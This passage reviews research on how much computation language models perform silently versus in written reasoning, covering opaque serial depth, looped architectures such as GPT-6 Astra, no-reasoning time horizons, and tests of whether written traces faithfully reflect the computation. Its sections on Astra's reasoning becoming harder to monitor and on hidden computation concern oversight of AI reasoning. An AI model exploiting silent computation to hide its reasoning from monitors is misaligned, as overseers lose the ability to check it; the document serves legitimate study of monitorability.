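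The frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had to produce the final state themselves. All did well on the first two kinds but fell to chance on the other two between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. The paper calls them "reasoning LLMs" without stating whether they could reason in text before answering. They probably could, because at roughly 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, 10,000 tokens of a StateBench program contain about 400 to 700 assignments, far more than any pretrained model is known to track without writing out its reasoning. These results are therefore poor evidence of what a model can compute in a single forward pass.

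### Late results and little practice

If neither the number of layers nor the theoretical limits explain the short reach, two explanations remain. One is that results arrive too late in the network. In Qwen3-8B, the fourth line of a chain becomes readable eight layers after the third. At that pace, the fifth would become readable around layer 25, but only layers up to about 22 can follow references. Sending the activations through those layers again helps the adapted model a great deal, as this explanation predicts.

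However, this can't be the whole explanation. In a looped model, a result computed late in one loop can still be used in the next, yet without an adapter Ouro's reach stopped growing after three loops.

The other explanation is that training seldom rewards long computation without written steps. A model rarely has to follow a long chain of assignments to predict the next token of ordinary code, and people who explain a calculation usually write out the steps. Models learn to follow long chains when training does reward it, as Li and colleagues' models, Wu and colleagues' small transformer, and Qwen3-8B with its adapter did.

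This seems the better explanation of the two, but the evidence is indirect because nobody seems to have pretrained two otherwise identical models on data that differ only in how often they reward silent steps. Both explanations could be true, since training on longer chains would push a model to resolve references in earlier layers.

### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare how much silent computation different designs allow, because some layers do more work than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a finer measure called opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest sequence of operations, each depending on the last, that a model can perform without passing through something a person can read. For an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens, so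 the measure covers one forward pass.

Each multiplication or addition of two numbers counts as one operation, as does applying a simple function to one number. A sum of *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n*, rounded up, because the numbers can be added in pairs. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

```
first hidden layer:    multiply (1) + activation (1)                   = 2
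second hidden layer:   multiply (1) + add 4 numbers (2) + activation (1) = 4
output:                multiply (1) + add 4 numbers (2)                = 3
total                                                                  = 9
```

Applied to Google's Gemma 3 models, with *T* for the number of tokens in the text, the method gives:

| Model | Depth | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
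| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly matters. For the 27B model, going from about 1,000 tokens to 131,000 adds only 140 operations.

These figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of the circuit that the network's design suggests, but a shallower one may exist. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network.

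A model also may not use all the depth that a high bound allows. The 27B model's reach is 3.6 lines, so the bound allows over 3,000 consecutive operations for every line it follows. Many of those operations add up the thousands of products in each matrix multiplication. The measure is more useful for comparing designs. In a recurrent network, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model's intermediate reasoning consists of vectors instead of words, depth is multiplied by the number of those vectors. Looping a block of layers adds the block's depth again for each extra pass.

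The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat written reasoning as readable because models learn to write from human text. They note that this assumption becomes less certain as developers train the reasoning more heavily to solve problems.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

Looping moved from research models to a leading commercial one in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that part of GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. In response, according to Kahn, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and he promised more details of the design later.

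*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as putting the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Loops count toward depth, so a block of 32 layers that runs twice has about the same depth as 64 layers that run once. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth or the number of loops in Astra, so the bound doesn't give a number of operations, but it does suggest that Astra isn't dramatically deeper than an ordinary large transformer.

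Safety researchers worry that someone could later raise the number of loops with little effort. Experiments on smaller looped models give mixed support for this, since extra loops helped greatly after suitable training but did little for Ouro and Huginn as released.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models without reasoning in text, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. The company's explanations mostly concern a related problem, which is that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design didn't give Astra more control over its written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI alignment researcher, attributed the drop in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's launch announcement,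 *GPT-6 Astra*, cites greater control over written reasoning on simpler tasks and an ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

None of these statements explains how Astra does more without writing out its steps. Calling it more intelligent describes the improvement but doesn't explain how the model completes the extra steps. Looping could help by sending results that arrive late back through the layers that use them. Better training could produce the same improvement without loops. OpenAI could separate the two effects by comparing Astra with a similar model trained without loops.

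### Time horizons before and after Astra

A time horizon measures silent computation by the difficulty of whole tasks rather than the number of steps. It is the time a person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured it for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting the models reason in text. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days).

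Horizons for software tasks with written reasoning have doubled about twice as fast as horizons without it. Ward and colleagues say this is because most progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. That fits with developers having had little reason to train models to reason at length without writing.

Their trend predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Astra seems well ahead of it. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covered only mathematics problems, so the result isn't directly comparable with the trend.

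On the broader set of benchmarks, Astra's horizon is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on ten of them. Fitting the usual curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gives 2.5 hours. Excluding the ones where Astra's score doesn't vary with difficulty gives about 9 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra fails them all, gives 19 minutes. A range of 8 minutes to an hour is plausible, but it depends on an assumption about tasks that nobody has tested.

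A horizon also can't be converted into a number of steps. A problem that takes a person half an hour may need many calculations that a model can do in parallel, or a method that the model recognizes at once. Questions that chain several facts come closer to measuring steps. One set asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a capital city's airport is named, and the versions differ in how they identify the city:

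| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 to 50 attempts, and the interface showed no reasoning tokens in any of them. Across 24 such prompts, Astra's limit appears to be about four or five facts when some are obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. This is a rough estimate from a small, informal set of questions. Astra can follow ten lookups when the prompt contains all the information, so recalling the facts may limit it more than the number of steps does.

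All these results for Astra come from testing its answers. OpenAI doesn't release the model's weights or hidden states, so outsiders can't train a probe to see whether Astra identifies Belgrade on the way to the element, or patch in another city to see whether the answer changes. A model might also skip steps, for example by going straight from the Danube to the inventor. No comparable figures seem to be public for models released after Astra.

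Extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The added tokens give the model more hidden states in which to work in parallel, but they don't make the forward pass deeper, because they go through the same layers as the rest of the prompt. The gain suggests that depth isn't the only limit on what a model can compute before it answers.

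## Executing a program in generated text

A model that can write before it answers might work through the example program like this:

```
a = 3
b = 3 + 2 = 5
a = 5 - 4 = 1
c = 1 + 5 = 6
```

To write the 5 on the second line, the model runs one forward pass over the program and everything it has written so far. The 3 and the 2 are already in the text, so the model only has to add them in this pass. It then appends the 5 to its input and reads it at the first layer of the next pass, like any number in the program. When the model needs `b` for the third line, it can look up the digit it wrote.

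Writing out a result lets later tokens use it even when the model computes it late in the network. Suppose the sum is ready only in the last of 36 layers. No later token could use it if the model didn't write it out. Once the model has written the 5, every later pass has it from the first layer. This applies only to the written token, and everything else in the hidden states stays at the layer where the model computed it.

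The table compares the two ways of answering, counting each name, number, symbol and line break as one token:

| | Answering at once | Writing the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sums in a row within one pass | 3 | 1 |
| Forward passes to produce the answer | 1 | 27 |
| Layers in sequence, for a 36-layer model | 36 | up to 972 |
| Where the values are | Hidden states | Text and hidden states |
| Effect of a wrong value | Later layers may use it, and nobody sees it | Later steps may use it, and a reader can find it |

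The overwritten variable is still a difficulty when the model writes out its trace. When the model starts the last line, the text contains both `a = 3` and a later line that gives `a` the value 1. If the model copies the old value, it writes `c = 3 + 5 = 8`.

Loops benefit more from a written trace because each iteration has its own tokens, whereas all iterations share the same tokens when the model reads the code. However, the trace grows with the number of steps executed, not with the length of the program. At 16 tokens per iteration, 1,000 iterations of a two-line loop body would take 16,000 tokens.

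### Which written steps the answer depends on

A model could write out steps and still get its answer some other way. Kudo and colleagues tested this by patching Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems of the form `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?`. The full written solution starts by restating both equations from the problem. It then gives the result `B = 5`, repeats the equation for A, puts in the 5 to get `A = 1 + 5`, and ends with `A = 6`.

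They replaced the hidden states of one equation with those from a problem with different numbers, four neighboring layers at a time. They kept the surrounding text fixed and let the model generate only the token they were testing. The patch succeeded if the model produced the other problem's value.

| Token tested | Where earlier patches worked | Where they had little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
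| The 5 in `B = 5` | `B = 2 + 3` in the solution | `B = 2 + 3` in the problem |
| The 5 in `A = 1 + 5` | `B = 5` | `B = 2 + 3`, in the problem or the solution |
| The 6 in `A = 6` | `A = 1 + 5` | The problem |

Each token depends on the most recent equation that contains the information needed to generate it. The model also seems to copy the result it has already written. The second row shows that it doesn't redo the addition, because patching `B = 2 + 3` didn't change the 5 in `A = 1 + 5`.

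Patching the problem has little effect because the solution restates each equation before working it out. After the patch, the model has an altered `B = 2 + 3` in the problem and an intact one in the solution, and it uses the one in the solution, which is nearer. Because the solution text was fixed, the patch also couldn't change what the model copied from the problem. In ordinary use, a model that misread the 2 as a 4 would write `B = 4 + 3` and carry the error through to an answer of 8. The result therefore shows where the model reads from once the steps are written, not that its first reading of the problem is unimportant.

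The pattern was clearest in the Qwen models other than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the other model families, patching the problem had a weak effect on the 5 in `B = 5`.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the computation behind the answer, at least in their controlled setting. The evidence for this is good but limited. Although the same model can solve 77.8% of these problems without writing any steps, it relies on the written steps when they are present.

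The setting is narrow, though, because the problems are short and the solved examples in the prompt showed the model exactly what to write. A model that reasons freely has to select which steps to include and may leave some out. Kudo and colleagues also tried a shorter format, `B = 5, A = 6`, in which the model has to take the numbers and operators from the problem, so patching the problem should have a much larger effect. They also cite earlier studies in which researchers replaced parts of the written reasoning with false content and concluded from the effect on the answers that the reasoning was not faithful enough.

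### Models trained on execution traces

Nye and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to write out the lines a Python function executes and the values it computes, a method they called scratchpad tracing. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, this worked better than training the models to predict the output directly.

Meta's Code World Model, described in *CWM*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. The model has 32 billion parameters and alternates between writing the state and writing the line that runs next. For the example program, leaving out some markers, it would write:

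| State before the line | Line |
|---|---|
| `{}` | `a = 3` |
| `{"a": "3"}` | `b = a + 2` |
| `{"a": "..", "b": "5"}` | `a = b - 4` |
| `{"a": "1", "b": ".."}` | `c = a + b` |
| `{"a": "..", "b": "..", "c": "6"}` | `print(c)` |

Two dots mean a value hasn't changed since the previous state. This saves tokens, but the model sometimes has to look further back. To compute `c`, it needs the 5 from the state before last. It also has to choose which line comes next. In straight-line code it can just copy the next line, but at a branch it has to work out whether the condition holds.

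Meta traced the execution of functions from online sources, solutions to programming contests, and tests from more than 21,000 software repositories. It also had another model rewrite traces as step-by-step explanations in English, and kept 75 million explanations after discarding those whose final output differed from the trace's. These explanations can skip repetitive parts, such as similar iterations of a loop.

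*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (March 2026) trains Meta's model further so that it no longer has to write every step. A debugger lets a programmer run one line at a time or jump ahead to a chosen line. The new model accepts the same commands and predicts the state after the jump. Its accuracy falls as a jump skips more states. It reliably predicts which line comes next, and most of its errors are in variables' values, so working out values seems harder for it than following control flow.

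On CRUXEval, the retrained model predicted a function's return value in one jump 77.9% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the original model in a comparable one-step test. The score rose to 83.2% when the prompt also specified the line with the return statement. The paper attributes the rise to the model having the return statement's location. Another possible reason is that the model writes out all the local variables at that line in this version, and some of them may serve as intermediate steps. Even the 77.9% score suggests that training can replace many written steps with silent computation. This supports the idea that models do little silent computation by default because ordinary training rarely rewards it.

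*StepCodeReasoner* (2026) also has the model write out only part of the execution. One model inserts print statements into a program, and the model under test predicts their output before giving its answer. The median number of print statements is three for CRUXEval functions and five for problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. A reader can then check a few chosen values without a full trace.

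### Accuracy with and without written steps

The fairest way to measure how much writing out a program's execution helps a model is to test the same model with and without it. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) does this with Llama 3.1 8B on CRUXEval. It also trains a version of the model to predict outputs directly, which shows how much of the gain comes from training alone.

| Model and task | Answering at once | Writing steps first |
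|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-step arithmetic | 77.8% | 99.5% with results only, 100% with full equations |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRUXEval | 37.8%, or 49.3% after training on outputs | up to almost 80% after training on traces |
| Meta's Code World Model, CRUXEval | 58.1% | 85.0% |

For Llama, direct training added 11.5 points, and training on traces added about 30 more. The figures for Meta's model come from two papers, so their prompts may differ. The 85.0% is from *Debugging code world models*, which had the model write a full trace for each of 800 functions. Meta's main reported score is higher, at 94.3%, with the model reasoning in ordinary language.

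### How errors accumulate

If each step of a trace is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the model never corrects one, then the probability that all *n* steps are right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

```
P(all n steps right) = p^n
0.99^100 = 0.366
```

A model that is 99% accurate on each step therefore completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. Small improvements in accuracy make a large difference to long traces:

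| Accuracy per step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

These figures are for a trace with no errors, but a wrong value doesn't always affect the answer. In the StateBench programs that only overwrite variables, about 8% of steps can affect the result. With 99% accuracy per step, a model would get all eight of those steps in a 100-step program right 92% of the time. In programs that update variables from their own values, about 76% of steps can affect the result, and the model would get all 76 right 47% of the time.

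Errors may also be far from independent. *Debugging code world models* tested Meta's model on functions that transform strings, for example by rotating them or adding a prefix. It selected 15 functions that the model handled well on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, and then applied several in a row:

| Functions in a row | Expected if errors were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
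| 2 | 91% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% |

The measured accuracy falls much faster than the formula predicts, so the later steps must be harder than the earlier ones. The paper attributes this to the way the model splits strings into tokens. For instance, the separator `-.` is a single token by itself, but that token doesn't appear when the string `a-.-.b` is tokenized, so the model can fail to find the separator. Each transformation can change the tokens considerably. The model made no errors on 70 programs that applied five functions in a row to numbers, lists and other types of data.

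In long traces, the model often goes wrong because it loses track of which line comes next. *Debugging code world models* tested it on programs of up to 128 lines, in which each line rearranges the values of five variables. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because the model wrote a next line that didn't match the program. All the following states were then wrong, even if the model updated them correctly. When the researcher supplied the right line at each step, the final state was correct 90% of the time after 128 lines, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.92% per update. The model was therefore very good at calculating the updates but failed to copy the next line from a long list of similar ones.

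A trace can also reach the token limit before it finishes. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 4.1% of traces, nearly as many as gave a wrong answer (4.5%).

A model that must strictly alternate between states and lines of code can't go back and fix a mistake. A model reasoning in ordinary language can, so the formula may underestimate how well models do when they check their work. This could partly explain why Meta's model scores higher when it reasons freely.

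### Benchmarks that ask for intermediate values

*Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced REval, a benchmark in which models answer four questions about each program: whether a given line runs, what value and type a variable has after that line, which line runs next, and what the program outputs. Across 15 models, average accuracy was 61.8% for outputs but only 35.6% for variables and 19.4% for the next line. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model tested, scored 82.6%, 71.4% and 57.7% on the same three tasks.

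A model can predict a program's output correctly without following its steps. One test function is named `largest_prime_factor`, and its description explains what it does, so a model given the input 15 can answer 5 from the name alone. When asked which line runs after the function updates its largest factor so far, GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeLlama-34B-Instruct chose the `return` statement, although the loop still had more numbers to check.

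REval also gives each model a consistency score. A model gets full credit for answering all four questions correctly and partial credit if it gets the first few right and none after that. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5 out of 100, so it can't have answered all four correctly in more than 42.5% of cases. Since it got 82.6% of the outputs right, it must have given the right output but at least one wrong answer about the execution in at least about 40% of cases. The 40% figure is approximate because the benchmark counts each output once but asks about several lines of the same program. The wrong answer may be about the path through the program rather than a variable's value.

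Writing out steps had mixed effects on CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, the only model tested with and without them. Its accuracy rose from 25.1% to 33.4% on variables and from 10.8% to 21.4% on the next line, but fell from 62.6% to 55.8% on outputs. A weak model that writes a wrong step may do worse than if it had guessed from the function's purpose.

Real software is harder than these short exercises. *CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 4,495 questions drawn from 744 Python, C and Java projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of 14 models, correctly predicted the result of three consecutive Python statements only about 20% of the time. No model exceeded 50% even on single Python statements. In loops, the models predicted the number of iterations most accurately and the values after the loop least accurately. Telling them to think step by step helped some models with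 loops but did little for single statements, where the usual obstacles were arithmetic and library calls. Written steps can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, and some library calls, such as those that read the clock, may return values that the code alone doesn't determine.

### How often a right output comes with wrong values

*CoRE* (2026) gives the most detailed figures for newer models, though those models all date from 2025. It has 60 problems, each with about four equivalent programs, and 243 questions about intermediate steps. For example, a model might have to give the value that a program assigns to an array element in the second iteration of a loop. A problem's outputs count as right only if the model correctly predicts every output of every program for that problem.

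CoRE also reports a combined score, which multiplies the result for outputs by the share of intermediate questions answered correctly, problem by problem. Dividing its average by the share of problems with all outputs right gives the last column of this table:

| Model and prompt | Problems with all outputs right | Intermediate questions right | The same, where all outputs were right |
|---|---|---|---|
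| GPT-5, direct | 84.6% | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, step by step | 87.9% | 64.9% | 63.4% |
| o3, direct | 83.5% | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| o3, step by step | 82.4% | 67.6% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct | 56.0% | 68.0% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, step by step | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude 4.5, direct | 65.9% | 62.4% | 59.8% |
| Claude 4.5, step by step | 68.1% | 64.2% | 64.4% |

With step-by-step prompts, these models got about 35% of the intermediate questions wrong even on problems where all their outputs were right. GPT-5 answered every intermediate question correctly on only 26.4% of problems, so on at least 61.5% of problems it must have gotten every output right but at least one intermediate value wrong.

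CoRE calls this "superficial execution" and attributes it to shortcuts, but the results leave room for doubt. If intermediate values were wrong because the models tracked the program poorly, the models should do better on the problems whose outputs they predict perfectly, but the last two columns are almost the same. Models with very different output scores also score similarly on the intermediate questions, mostly between 60% and 70%. Both patterns would be expected if many of the questions were ambiguous or had answers in an unexpected format, although human experts did check them.

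GPT-5 and o3 may also have scored very low with direct prompts because they misread the intermediate questions. The direct prompt for outputs gives the model a statement to complete about what the function returns, and the intermediate questions may have used a similar prompt. The scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude 4.5 did not collapse with direct prompts.

The model answers each intermediate question in a separate run, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model used a wrong value in the run that produced the right output.

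### Comparing a written trace with a probed state

A probe and a written trace can give different values for the same variable. Kudo and colleagues saw this in problems that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong. In one, the correct value of B was 4, which a probe found at an earlier token, but the model wrote 0. They suggest that the model may encode computed digits and digits from the problem similarly and so confuse them.

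The probe and the trace can also differ because a probe on the program's own tokens detects what the model has worked out while reading, and the trace records what it works out later, one forward pass at a time. A probe may therefore find no 1 at the end of line 3 even though the model later writes `a = 5 - 4 = 1`. The model may also take a shortcut when it answers immediately, such as going straight from `b` to `c`, but write the 1 in a trace because the format requires it.

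To compare them fairly on the example program, an experimenter can:

1. Run the program to get the true values.
2. Have the model write a trace, always choosing its most probable token so that chance doesn't affect the result.
3. Probe the hidden state at the equals sign just before the written 1. One token later, the probe could simply read the digit.
4. Compare the probe's value, the written value and the true value, and repeat this for many programs.

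The probes need their own training examples from this position. The earlier control, a probe for a sum that the program never computes, is especially important here because the 5 and the 4 come just before the equals sign, so a probe could do the subtraction itself.

| Probe finds | Model writes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | They agree on the right value |
| 1 | 3 | The later layers favored the old value of `a` |
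| 3 | 1 | The probe is wrong, or read a layer that still held the old value |
| 3 | 3 | The model used the old value before it reached this layer |

Most disagreements between the probe and the written values may come from probe errors. Suppose the probe is right 95% of the time, the written values are right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probe alone is wrong in 4.95% of cases and the written value alone in 0.95%, so probe errors cause about 84% of these disagreements. Studying the model's errors therefore requires programs on which it makes more of them.

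A last test shows which value the model uses when it continues the trace. The experimenter changes the written 1 to a 2 and lets the model continue. If it writes `c = 2 + 5 = 7`, it is using the value in the text. If it writes `c = 1 + 5 = 6`, it has either kept the 1 in its hidden states or computed it again from the program. Blocking attention from the last line of the trace to the program distinguishes these two cases, but only if no other token in the trace carries a copy of the 1.
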